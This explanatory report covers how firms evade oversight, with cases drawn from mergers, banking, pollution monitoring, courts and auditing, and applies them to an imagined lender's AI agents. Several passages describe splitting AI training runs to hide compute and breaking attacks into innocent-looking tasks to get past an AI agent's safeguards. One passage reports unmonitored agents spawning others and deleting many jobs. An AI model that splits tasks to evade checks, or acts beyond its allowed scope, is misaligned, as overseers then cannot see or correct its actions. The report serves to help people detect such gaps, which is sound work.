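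Companies also showed little sign of manipulating deals to avoid the threshold. The working paper found no bunching just below it, and only about 10% of the proposed purchases were part of a partial sale of a company. About 20 sales of single clinics between large chains involved unusually large increases in concentration, as one would expect if the chains were selling their most problematic clinics separately. But most of the exempt purchases seem to have escaped review simply because they were small.

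### Deals that companies shaped to avoid notification

US law forbids companies to structure a merger to avoid notification, and the working paper put the penalty at more than $42,000 a day. Wollmann's appendix to the 2019 study had cited that ban as a reason not to expect bunching. It also explained that bunching would be hard to measure at the new threshold because 293 deals were valued at exactly $50 million, while a $100,000-wide band on either side contained only about five to ten.

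The threshold has been easier to study since 2005, when it began to follow economic growth and often land on less memorable figures, such as $101 million in 2022. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023) found about 40% more deals than expected just below it. Their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that the excess moved with the threshold each year. They found no such excess among hotel and property deals, which are always exempt, or just below the following year's threshold, and a preference for round numbers would not produce this pattern.

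Their study also suggests how companies keep the official price down. The deals more often included "earnouts", which are payments that depend on how the acquired business performs later. Earnouts give the buyer more discretion over the deal's stated value. Sellers accepted lower prices, but they were more likely to receive cash and their chief executives were more likely to keep their jobs. Retail prices rose after some of these deals.

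Aggarwal and Baxamusa, in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, studied purchases of publicly traded companies, whose share prices make the deal value hard to manipulate. They found no bunching, but companies that merged below the threshold cut research and investment more than those that merged just above it, and their markets became less competitive. As with dialysis, the exemption seems to have allowed harm that did not depend on anyone adjusting the price.

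All these comparisons are limited because companies often don't publish what they paid. Wollmann, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023), found no public value for about 60% of more than 123,000 US mergers. Relative to deals with disclosed values, those with undisclosed values increased by nearly 50% after the 2001 change, and a growing share of them were between competitors. Many antitrust lawyers warn clients that publicity can alert the authorities to a deal they would otherwise miss.

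Wollmann recovered some missing prices from company accounts. If a buyer reported spending $40 million in cash on acquisitions in a year when it made only one, that deal must have cost about $40 million. Most of the recovered values were between $10 million and $100 million, so the old rules would have required notification. Earlier estimates, which used only published prices, missed more than half of the business affected.

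A company can also avoid a purchase. HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026) discusses Nvidia's deal with Groq, a maker of AI chips. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and agreed to hire its key employees instead of buying its shares or assets, and the companies apparently did not notify the authorities. Under Rule 801.90, officials must ignore a structure that companies adopted to avoid notification and look at the substance of the deal, but they still have to show why the companies chose that structure.

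In March 2026, the FTC's top antitrust official said such deals appear designed solely to avoid reporting, according to *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (Koenig, 2026). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) in June that the companies believe they don't have to file at all. The agency has become better at discovering these deals early, but it may still learn of one only after it is complete.

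### Splitting cash deposits

Banking law deals with splitting more directly. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, and must add together same-day transactions that they know are by or for the same person. Splitting a transaction to avoid a report, known as "structuring", has been a crime since 1986, even if the money was obtained legally and each deposit would be legal on its own.

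Proving why someone divided the money is difficult. In *Ratzlaf v. United States*, a gambler who owed a casino $160,000 went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for just under $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year, but prosecutors still have to prove that the person meant to avoid the report.

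The broader offence also caught people who had done little harm. A shopkeeper might deposit $9,000 at a time because her insurance covers no more cash than that, or because a bank clerk said smaller deposits mean less paperwork. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax criticised the Internal Revenue Service for seizing money under this law mainly from people and businesses that had earned it legally. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

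A run of $9,900 payments therefore gives the lender good reason to ask questions, but not to punish someone automatically. The lender could start by asking what the payments were for and who chose the amounts.

### Clean air on inspection days

Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses local monitors to decide whether counties meet national limits on fine particles in the air. Many monitors run only once every six days because daily measurement costs about twice as much. The EPA publishes the dates a year in advance.

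*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored days with pollution on the five unmonitored days between them, at 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, a gap similar to the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit, and nearly vanished when the air had recently been clean.

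Weather and traffic do not normally follow a six-day cycle, so few other causes could produce this pattern. Zou also found no gap near monitors that ran every day. The gap disappeared when a six-day monitor closed, although the official calendar still showed which days would have been monitored.

Monitoring every three days seemed to help a lot. The average gap at sites on that schedule was under 0.3% and could have been due to chance, although Zou found a response at some sites far from a daily monitor.

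Local governments, which face penalties when their counties exceed the limits, may contribute to the gap. Zou found that they were about 10% more likely on monitored days to issue warnings asking residents to drive less and save energy. But the schedule appeared to affect only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so they probably explain only part of the gap. The study could not identify which factories or officials were responsible for the rest.

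After a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days it would have run but barely changed on the others, which suggests that people had cut pollution on monitored days without shifting it to unmonitored ones. The schedule therefore seems to have made one day in six slightly cleaner while giving the EPA too favourable a picture of the other five. At the lender, by contrast, staff who hold back default notices during an audit would still send them the following week.

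Local agencies can also leave gaps in the record by switching off an air-quality monitor. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors for shutdowns that coincided with expected bad air. They found clusters of monitors with suspicious shutdown patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

### Computing-power thresholds for AI models

Several AI laws use the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough measure of its risk. They count it in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is a single calculation. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). California's SB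 53 uses a threshold ten times higher, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs.

Research on avoiding these thresholds mostly describes what developers could do, not what they have done. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that a developer could improve a model by training it on another model's outputs, which may take much less computing than training an equally capable model from scratch. The developer could train a "teacher" model above the threshold but sell only the smaller model that learned from it. Whether this worked would depend on whether the authorities checked models kept for internal use.

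Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it do more computing each time someone uses it. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold rules and found that none imposes duties based on this kind of computing. Giving a model longer to work on each answer is ordinary commercial practice, so a developer could stay below a training threshold this way without intending to avoid the rules.

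A developer might also divide a training run between several cloud companies so that none of them sees the total compute used. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting cash deposits to avoid reporting requirements. EU law counts the cumulative compute used to train a model, so dividing the work would not change the developer's legal duties, but it could make a breach harder to detect. The paper says that newer training methods make this more feasible, but that it is unclear how likely anyone is to try it.

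The evidence is better that a threshold can miss capable models even when no one is trying to avoid it. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

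This is not an admission of avoidance, because Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> since June, and McCandlish expects that to bring more Claude models under regulation. As with the dialysis clinics, the problem is that size has become a poor guide to potential harm.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs could burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks put leading models at roughly 10<sup>27</sup> FLOPs. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figures, though other developers may use much more computing than Anthropic.

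The main developers usually keep their training figures secret, so outsiders can't determine whether they deliberately keep models below the threshold, or publicly test whether an unusual number of models fall just under it. Even with full disclosure, there may be too few large models each year to distinguish such an excess from chance. A regulator would probably learn more by examining the records of individual models that came close to the threshold.

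### Payment limits and divided tasks

There seems to be no public data on how often staff split or resize the payments that AI agents make. The merger and pollution studies show that people respond to this kind of rule when they have enough to gain, but not how common the practice is among the lender's own staff. The lender could find that out from its payments ledger, which records every payment, reviewed or not.

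The lender could apply its $10,000 limit to each recipient's total over 30 days. This would stop the three refunds of $8,000 from going out unreviewed, much as US merger officials add earlier purchases of a company's shares to the latest one. But a supplier that receives $3,000 every week would also exceed the limit every month, and reviewers would soon learn to approve its payments without checking them. A higher limit for regular suppliers, based on what they normally receive, would avoid most of these reviews.

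Adding up payments by recipient would not catch small errors that affect many people. The money agent could wrongly withhold $200 from each of 5,000 borrowers, a total of $1 million, without making a single large payment. To catch this, the lender would need another trigger, such as an unusual number of similar decisions in one day.

A task can also avoid review because no single step looks important. Suppose the lender's agents mark a borrower's income as verified, raise the credit limit, postpone the next repayment and pay out $9,500. The lender's settings don't require approval for any of these steps, so all four take effect. Together they amount to a new loan that a loan officer might have refused.

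This example is imaginary, but people have used the same method to get past an AI company's safeguards. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding agent for much of a spying campaign. The hackers broke the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent, and they told the model it was doing defensive security testing. This shows that dividing a task can defeat checks on individual steps, though it is little evidence of how often ordinary companies do it.

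The lender could instead have a person approve the overall result, in this case a $9,500 increase in a borrower's debt. The reviewer would make fewer decisions but have more to read for each one. An automated monitor could help by grouping the steps by account.

The lender could copy Zou's method and compare the letter log for the weeks of the auditor's quarterly visits with the log for other weeks. If default notices fell by a third during every audit and jumped the week after, someone was probably holding them back. Month-end routines could produce a similar pattern, so moving one audit to the middle of a quarter would help show whether the dip moved with it.

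## Choosing the regulator, court or auditor

A lender that holds back default notices until the auditor leaves has to plan the delay, and a comparison of its letter logs can expose it. Hiring an auditor who never asks about default notices may be easier.

When some overseers are stricter than others, an organisation that can choose among them can pick a lenient one. The harm is greater if overseers gain from being picked, because a strict overseer then loses fees, cases or influence and has a reason to become more lenient.

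Being able to choose an overseer can inflate results even when every overseer is honest and equally strict. Suppose the lender's letter agent deserves a score of 70 out of 100. Three auditors assess it independently, and their scores are normally distributed around 70 with a standard deviation of 5. If the lender commissions all three audits and publishes the highest score, that score will average about 74. The lender gains more when the auditors disagree more, so shopping around should help most with things that are hard to assess.

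### Bank examiners who take turns

A US bank can choose a national or state charter (its licence to operate), and the charter determines who supervises it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, its state's banking department and a federal agency, which is either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

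Riskier banks may have chosen the supervisor they expected to be gentler, so comparing the ratings of national and state banks would not show which supervisors are stricter. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) instead compares the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, under a policy intended to reduce paperwork. The schedule determines who examines a bank, regardless of the bank's condition.

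Examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). These are the shares of rating changes that came from each side:

| Rating change | Federal examiners | State examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

On average, a bank's rating worsened by about 0.07 points at its first federal examination and recovered by about 0.05 at the next state examination. The gap between federal and state ratings was widest for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits while federal examiners were in charge. Some banks seem to have tidied their accounts before a federal examination, so the true difference in strictness may be larger.

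The stricter examiners may have been wrong. States with relatively lenient examiners had more bank failures, and a bank with a wider gap between its federal and state ratings was more likely to fail later. But state examiners were most lenient where local unemployment was high, and a weak economy also causes banks to fail. Agarwal and colleagues attributed the leniency to concern for the local economy and a shortage of money and staff. They found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at the banks.

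The study shows that banks would have gained by shopping for lenient supervisors, but it can't show that they did, because the rotation took away their choice. Banks' decisions to enter or relocate to a state were related to the gap between its examiners and the federal ones, though few banks in the rotation changed charter or moved. The rotation covered only banks with a recent rating of 1 or 2 and left out the largest.

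The clearest single case, from outside the rotation, is the mortgage lender Countrywide. In 2007 it moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which relied on fees from the institutions it supervised. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the official inquiry into the financial crisis, report that Countrywide's previous regulators had been examining its property appraisals more closely and had criticised one of its riskier types of mortgage.

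### The patent courts of Texas

In patent cases, the plaintiff chooses the court. For many years, if a company sold its products nationwide, a patent owner could sue it in almost any federal district. Many chose the Eastern District of Texas, which has no major cities or technology firms. Klerman and Reilly (2016) report in *Forum Selling* that the district's share of US patent cases rose from 13% in 2007 to 28% in 2014 and 44% in the first half of 2015.

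Some of that rise comes from a change in how plaintiffs filed. Until Congress banned the practice in September 2011, they often sued many unrelated companies in a single case, especially in East Texas. In 2010 the district had 10% of the cases but 25% of the defendants. After the ban, plaintiffs filed separate suits, and the district's share of cases rose from 12% in 2011 to 23% in 2012.

Klerman and Reilly argue that some of the district's judges wanted patent cases, probably for prestige and to help the local economy, and adjusted their procedures to attract them. One judge said that after joining the court he "sought out patent cases". Plaintiffs could largely choose their judge by selecting a courthouse from a drop-down menu when they filed. In patent cases only, the judges also required parties to get permission before asking for summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial. Defendants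 make most of these requests, and patent owners win more than 60% of trials, so a defendant who can't end a case early has more reason to settle.

Only 0.8% of the district's patent cases ended in summary judgment, compared with 3.7% elsewhere. That comparison has a selection problem, because plaintiffs may have taken different cases to Texas, and a suit that the defendant settles in the first month never reaches summary judgment. Others credit the district's popularity to its jurors or its short queues. The permission rule is better evidence, because the judges applied it only to patent cases. Still, a court with hundreds of patent cases might want such a rule anyway.

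Since the Supreme Court's May 2017 decision in *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods*, a patent owner can sue a US company only in the state where it is incorporated or in a district where it has a regular place of business. The first two rows below come from IPWatchdog's *Patent Litigation Shows Shift Towards Delaware, Decrease in High-Volume Plaintiff Filings* (2018). The last comes from Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report*, which may count cases slightly differently.

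| Period | East Texas | Delaware | US patent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the ruling | 36% | 12% | 4,487 |
| Year after the ruling | 13% | 23% | 3,936 |
| 2025 | 27.7% | 11.4% | 4,531 |

East Texas lost about 1,100 cases in the first year, while Delaware, where many companies are incorporated, gained about 370. The national total fell by 551, so some plaintiffs seem to have moved and others to have given up. But the ruling may not explain the whole decline. Plaintiffs who file ten or more cases a year filed 606 fewer, possibly for other reasons, such as successful challenges to their patents.

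Within a few years, patent plaintiffs had come to favour another court. In 2018 Alan Albright, a former patent litigator, became the only federal judge in Waco, in the Western District of Texas. Anderson and Gugliuzza describe in *Federal Judge Seeks Patent Cases* how he promoted his court in talks to patent lawyers and comments to the media. By 2021, Waco was receiving a quarter of the country's patent cases.

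In July 2022 the district began assigning new Waco patent cases at random among twelve judges. Ganglmair, Helmers and Love (2024) found in *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* that Albright's share of the new cases fell from 100% to 11%, and new filings fell by 71%, from 76 a month to 22. This is better evidence of shopping than the East Texas figures, because the law and the rules on who could sue in Waco stayed the same, and plaintiffs lost only the near-certainty of getting Albright.

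Random assignment also let the researchers compare judges on similar cases. Albright scheduled trials earlier, and his cases were less likely to raise the question of whether the invention was of a kind that can be patented. Neither finding means he decided cases wrongly. Two of the three researchers had funding from a technology industry association whose members include frequent targets of patent suits.

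A patent lawyer who represents corporate defendants defended the court in The Texas Lawbook. He said that patent owners had chosen Waco for Albright's experience and predictable procedures, and that defendants there "fared just as well as plaintiffs". Predictability is a believable motive, but the results are weaker evidence, because plaintiffs who expected a friendly court may have brought worse cases. Ganglmair and colleagues found that owners of valuable but low-quality patents were especially likely to leave once they could no longer choose their judge, which fits the expectation of a friendly court better than a search for expertise.

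East Texas has since recovered its lead. Finnegan's *East Texas Reclaims Its Patent Crown* (2026) counts 1,245 new cases there in 2025, nearly double the number two years earlier. The law firm attributes this to the many companies that still have operations in the district and to West Texas becoming less attractive to plaintiffs. One East Texas judge, Rodney Gilstrap, oversaw 19% of new US patent litigation that year, according to RPX's *Judge Gilstrap Was Still on Top in 2025* (2026).

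### Shopping for credit ratings

Companies that issue bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate those bonds. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* tested whether they choose the more generous agencies. It estimated how favourably each agency tended to view a company's bonds compared with other agencies, and found that the more favourable agencies were more likely to rate that company's new bonds. The pattern was strongest for bonds with only one rating and for complex bonds, as one would expect if companies gain most from shopping for ratings when agencies disagree. Companies also often delayed a less favourable rating until they had sold the bond.

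Bonds with upwardly biased ratings were more likely to be downgraded and to default. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that a company hires the agency that understands it best, and that this agency rates it higher because it is better informed. If that were the reason, the higher ratings should have proved accurate. It is harder to tell whether companies shopped for high ratings or agencies rated generously to keep clients. Investors seem to have allowed for the bias, so they may not have lost much from it.

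Requiring several ratings helps only if the raters don't make the same mistakes. *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2016) found that among mortgage-backed securities below the top AAA grade, those with one rating lost more than those with several, which suggests that the pessimistic ratings never reached the market. But 93% of AAA securities had two or three AAA-level ratings, and these agreed 97% of the time. The agencies still downgraded many AAA mortgage securities later.

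US life insurers provide a newer case, in which the investor pays for the rating. Regulators require insurers to hold more capital against bonds with worse ratings. Some bonds have only a private rating, which the agency shows to the insurer and its regulator but not to the market. Life insurers held $478 billion of these bonds in 2025, about ten times as much as in 2017. They say private ratings protect sensitive information.

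Drexler and Polacek (2026) tested that explanation in *Market Knows Best*. A capital reform that regulators proposed in 2017 raised requirements more for some insurers than for others. If confidentiality were the only reason for private ratings, both groups should have used them similarly, but the insurers facing larger increases used them more. Judging by later defaults, the private ratings were too generous by about one step on the rating scale overall, and by about three for investment-grade bonds, the safer part of the market. The bonds also paid higher yields, but much of the extra yield compensated investors for the difficulty of selling them, so treating the whole difference as hidden default risk would greatly overstate how inflated the ratings were.

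### When choice helps

Supporters of the American system of bank charters argue that a bank should be able to leave a regulator that is arbitrary or politically driven, and that competition encourages regulators to drop pointless rules. State examiners may also know local borrowers better. State charters tend to have lower fees, which suits small banks, while banks that want branches in several states often prefer a national charter. A change of regulator is therefore weak evidence of avoidance unless it follows a specific dispute, as Countrywide's did.

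Klerman and Reilly, who criticize what happened in Texas, think competition between courts can be good when both sides choose. Two companies signing a contract don't yet know which of them will sue, so both want a fair and efficient court. New York attracts many such contracts and has set up a commercial division with expert judges and streamlined procedures. In patent suits the plaintiff chooses alone, so a court that wants more cases has to please plaintiffs.

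The lender's AI audits are closer to the patent suits. The lender picks the auditor, while the borrower who might receive a wrongful default notice has no say and may never learn about the audit. A bank that buys the lender's loans could refuse to rely on an auditor it considers too lenient, much as bond investors discount generous ratings, but it would mainly care about bad loans.

### Moving AI decisions outside the EU

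If the lender operates in the EU, it might hire a contractor in another country to run its scoring agent. Yew and colleagues list distancing a system from the EU market as a strategy for avoiding the AI Act. However, the Act covers organisations in the EU that deploy AI systems, and anyone who puts a system on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it. Moving the servers abroad would therefore not, by itself, take the lender outside the Act.

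One of the Act's recitals describes an arrangement much like the lender's. A company in the EU sends data to a contractor outside the EU, which runs a high-risk system and sends back the results. According to the recital, the Act covers the contractor partly to prevent companies from circumventing its rules.

The lender's lawyers would probably look next at the word "output". If the contractor's staff read the agent's scores and write short recommendations in their own words, the contractor could argue that the lender uses only the staff's opinions and that the AI's output never reaches the EU. This is another use of a nominal human decision-maker, this time in another country. The SCHUFA judgment suggests that EU judges would look at how strongly the recommendations relied on the scores, though that case concerned a different law. The recital also refers to output "intended" for use in the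 EU, so a foreign company could argue that it never meant its results to go there.

Enforcement could be a bigger weakness than the wording. An authority can question the lender, but it may struggle to inspect a contractor's logs on another continent. The Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU, whom the authority can contact. Yew and colleagues still think that companies can exploit differences between jurisdictions. Few cases have been documented so far, but this is weak evidence that companies won't move, because the duties for credit scoring were postponed and lenders have had little reason to do so.

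### Keeping products out of Europe

Developers have been more open about withholding products. Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 under a licence that denies the right to use them to people who live in the EU and companies based mainly there. The restriction does not apply to end users of products that contain the models, so a US company could build Llama 4 into a service and offer it to Europeans. That company would then have to consider its own duties under the Act.

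Not every such decision is an attempt to avoid AI rules. When Meta said in 2024 that it would hold back this type of model, it blamed unpredictable European regulation, and the main dispute at the time was over training on Europeans' personal data. In September 2025, Apple delayed live translation through its AirPods in the EU and blamed a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. Companies may also exaggerate the burden of a rule they want lawmakers to change.

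A product that nobody in the EU can use does not bypass EU oversight, because it takes no unreviewed actions there. Europeans get neither its benefits nor its risks. There is a gap in oversight only if the product affects them anyway, for instance when a foreign company uses it to decide whether to lend to them.

### Hiring one's own AI auditor

New York City's hiring law makes an audit compulsory but still leaves the employer a lot of choice. The auditor must not have helped to develop or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the software seller. But the employer selects and pays the auditor, and only has to publish the most recent audit, so an employer that dislikes one result could commission another audit. It could also withhold the result, as some of the audit firms' clients seem to have done.

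For the few high-risk systems that need an outside assessment, mainly some biometric ones, EU rules make it difficult for a provider to collect several verdicts and use the best. In most cases the provider can choose any approved assessment body, but it must declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another. The bodies must also tell each other about refusals. A provider can still start with the body it expects to be most lenient. Credit-scoring systems do not need an outside assessment, so the lender could decide whether to have an audit, who performs it and what it covers.

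A lender may have good reasons to change auditors, such as a lower price or a firm that knows more about lending. The change looks worse if the lender dismissed the old auditor soon after a critical draft and the new one asked for fewer records. The lender's board could ask which other firms managers approached, whether any of them produced findings, and who decided the audit's scope. Assigning auditors at random would remove the lender's choice.

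The board could also borrow the bank study's design and have the old and new auditors review the same few hundred letters without seeing each other's conclusions. If the old auditor finds 30 wrongful default notices and the new one finds 8, the agent can't have caused the difference. Someone would then have to read the disputed letters to find out whether the old auditor was too harsh or the new one too lenient.

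## Counting the actions that should have been reviewed

Two auditors can disagree about a default notice only if both receive it. If the lender's letter agent sent 3,000 notices last quarter and the file given to the auditors contains 600, even the strictest auditor will judge only those 600.

The checkpoint's own log isn't enough to measure coverage, because it records only the actions that reached the checkpoint, and coverage also depends on how many should have. A log with 520 approvals looks the same whether the agents took 525 actions that required review that month or 5,000. Numbering the entries would expose deletions, but not actions that bypassed the checkpoint, since those were never logged. Similarly, a dashboard may report that reviewers handled 100% of requests, but that figure includes only the requests they received.

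### Records that a deployer keeps anyway

The denominator, the number of actions that should have been reviewed, has to come from a record that would exist without the checkpoint. The best records come from someone outside the team that runs the agents, who keeps them for another purpose and would notice mistakes. The lender already has several records of this kind.

| Record | What the lender can count | What it misses |
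|---|---|---|
| Bank statements | Every payment that left an account | Refusals, default notices and changes to loan terms |
| Code history | Every change that engineers merged into the lender's software | Changes that someone made directly on a live server |
| Email logs and the printing company's invoices | Messages and letters sent | Messages from personal accounts |
| List of logins and access keys | Every agent or person able to act, and when each key was last active | What they did, and who did it if several share a key |
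| AI provider's bill | How much text the lender's agents read and wrote | Agents on the lender's own machines or on personal accounts |

The provider's bill is the crudest of these records, but it can reveal an agent that nobody knew about. Providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Suppose the June bill covers 2.6 billion tokens, excluding the monitor's own use, and the monitor's records show that it read 1.9 billion. The monitor did not read the other 27%. Those tokens may all have come from harmless testing, but the lender now has a reason to check whose access keys used them.

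Some actions leave no direct trace, so the lender has to work out how many there were. For example, it can estimate loan refusals by subtracting approved, withdrawn and pending applications from the total received. It can find changes made directly on a live server by comparing the software running there with the last approved version.

Someone then has to decide which entries the checkpoint should have covered, and should base that decision on the written policy, not the checkpoint's settings. Counting only the actions covered by the lender's settings would leave out default notices, and measured coverage could be 100%.

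### Reconciling approvals with bank statements

Reconciliation means comparing a checkpoint's records with an independent record of the same activity to find what is missing. The lender could use it to check whether a person approved every payment above $10,000 that its money agent made in June.

1. **Get the statements from the bank.** The lender's internal auditor asks the bank for a list of all the lender's accounts, along with their June statements. The bank lists four accounts, but the approval system's documentation mentions only three.
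2. **Apply the policy.** The statements show 640 outgoing payments above $10,000. The bank's login records show that employees made 90 of them, such as rent and tax payments, which the rule doesn't cover. The remaining 550 are the denominator.
3. **Match payments to approvals.** The log contains 520 approvals. The auditor pairs each one with a later payment that has the same reference, recipient and amount. Each approval can count only once, or a single approval could cover two identical payments. This produces 480 pairs and leaves 70 payments and 40 approvals.
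4. **Clear up innocent mismatches.** Of the 40 approvals, 18 belong to June payments with mistyped references, 12 were for payments that left in July, and 10 were for payments that staff later cancelled. Another seven June payments had approvals from late May.
5. **Trace the rest.** That leaves 45 payments without approval. The agent made 31 of them from the fourth account, which the lender opened in April for a new type of loan and never connected to the approval system. It made 11 with an old login that skips the approval queue. Nobody can explain the other three.

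| | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Approved beforehand | 505 | $8.8 million |
| Not approved | 45 | $2.2 million |
| **All covered payments** | **550** | **$11.0 million** |

The checkpoint covered 92% of the payments but only 80% of the money, because the unapproved payments were nearly three times as large on average. Value is often a better measure of risk than the number of payments, but a larger payment isn't always riskier. A $200,000 loan to a borrower staff have checked carefully may be safer than a $12,000 refund to a new bank account.

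The result depends heavily on the first step. If the auditor had used the lender's own list of three accounts, the 31 payments from the fourth would have been missing from the denominator, and coverage by count would have been 97%. Approvals without payments can help catch this kind of mistake. If many of them are unexplained, the money may have left from an account whose statement the auditor doesn't have.

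### JPMorgan's missing orders

JPMorgan had a reconciliation process, but it excluded the data where the largest gap arose. Firms that handle futures trades must watch their own and their clients' orders for manipulation. One form is spoofing, in which a trader places orders he plans to cancel to mislead others about supply or demand. Around 2014, JPMorgan's brokerage business began using an outside company's software to look for such conduct in futures trading.

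In June 2021, while adding a new exchange, J.P. Morgan discovered that data from many existing ones was not reaching its surveillance systems properly. According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* (2024), the gaps affected at least 30 trading venues, and some went back to at least 2014. On one US exchange, the bank failed to surveil billions of order messages between 2014 and 2021, more than 99% of the total. The bank said these came largely from three algorithmic trading firms with "sponsored access", which generally means a client sends orders straight to an exchange under a member firm's name.

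Trading algorithms can place and cancel orders very quickly, so 99% of messages may have accounted for a much smaller share of completed trades. The gap is still nearly as serious, because a spoofer's cancelled orders are what the surveillance should detect.

This happened because JPMorgan had not configured certain data feeds to deliver complete data. It checked every quarter that some of its surveillance data was complete, but it left out feeds that came directly from exchanges because it assumed this "golden source" needed no testing. The exchanges' data may well have been accurate, but some of it could still fail to reach the bank. An exchange's own count of orders would have been an excellent denominator for measuring how much of the data arrived.

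The gap also undermined JPMorgan's September 2020 settlement of a CFTC spoofing case. When it settled, the bank told the agency that its systems now surveilled trades on more than 40 futures and options exchanges. That figure did not measure how many orders from each exchange reached the software. The bank says it first learned of the gaps in 2021, when it reported them. Johnson (2024) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action* that the improvements central to the 2020 settlement had failed, and that relying on an outside company's software was no defence.

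Three regulators fined JPMorgan a total of about $448 million in 2024. In March, the OCC (2024), which supervises national banks, fined the bank $250 million, and the Federal Reserve Board (2024) fined it about $98.2 million. In May, the CFTC set a $200 million penalty but credited $100 million of the other fines towards it.

As with the bankers' text messages, the fines don't show how much harm the gaps did. Banking Dive quotes a February 2024 filing in which JPMorgan said it had almost finished reviewing the missed data and had found no employee misconduct or harm to clients or the market. The bank was reviewing its own failure, but the CFTC's order also describes configuration errors and a bad assumption, not concealment. JPMorgan's failure looks like neglect, whereas TD Bank chose to leave most of its transactions out of automated monitoring.

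The regulators' remedies addressed the denominator, meaning all the trading that should have been under surveillance. The CFTC ordered the bank to report how much trading on each affected venue had gone unmonitored, and for how long. An independent consultant had to assess whether the bank kept a complete list of its trading venues and whether it reconciled its data automatically, or used other controls where automation was impossible. The OCC required the bank to seek its "non-objection" before adding any new venue.

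The lender could adopt a similar rule that nobody may use a new bank account or printing company until the checkpoint's owner has confirmed that its activity reaches the checkpoint. This would have prevented the 31 unapproved payments. The OCC ended its order against JPMorgan in March 2026. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps* (2026) notes that the OCC did not explain why, so outsiders can't tell what level of coverage satisfied the regulator.

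### OpenAI's 99.9 percent

In March 2026, OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. An AI monitor reads everything a coding agent saw and did, including its written reasoning, and sends the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. OpenAI said the remaining traffic, less than 0.1%, came mainly from custom or local setups, and that it was working to monitor that too.

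The 99.9% figure is unusually high, and publishing it was useful, but the remaining 0.1% can still be a lot. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) over five months. If the 99.9% refers to trajectories, up to 10,000 could have gone unmonitored for every ten million monitored. With 30 million monitored, that would be up to 30,000, or about 200 a day. If "traffic" means the amount of text, the number could be very different, because a few long tasks can produce as much text as thousands of short ones.

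How much this matters depends on how risky the unmonitored work is. The table assumes that the monitor covers exactly 99.9% of sessions.

| Average risk of an unmonitored session, compared with a monitored one | Risk-weighted coverage |
|---|---|
| The same | 99.9% |
| 10 times as high | 99.0% |
| 100 times as high | 90.9% |
| 1,000 times as high | 50.0% |

Unmonitored sessions would have to be about 1,000 times as risky as monitored ones to account for half of the risk. That seems unlikely if the unmonitored sessions are mostly employees' experiments on their own laptops. It is more plausible for a few homemade tools that can change training code or access a model's weights.

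A case at Anthropic shows that unmonitored work can involve sensitive systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents, which were also unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and Anthropic found out only because of the deletion. The company believes the agent was trying to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record.

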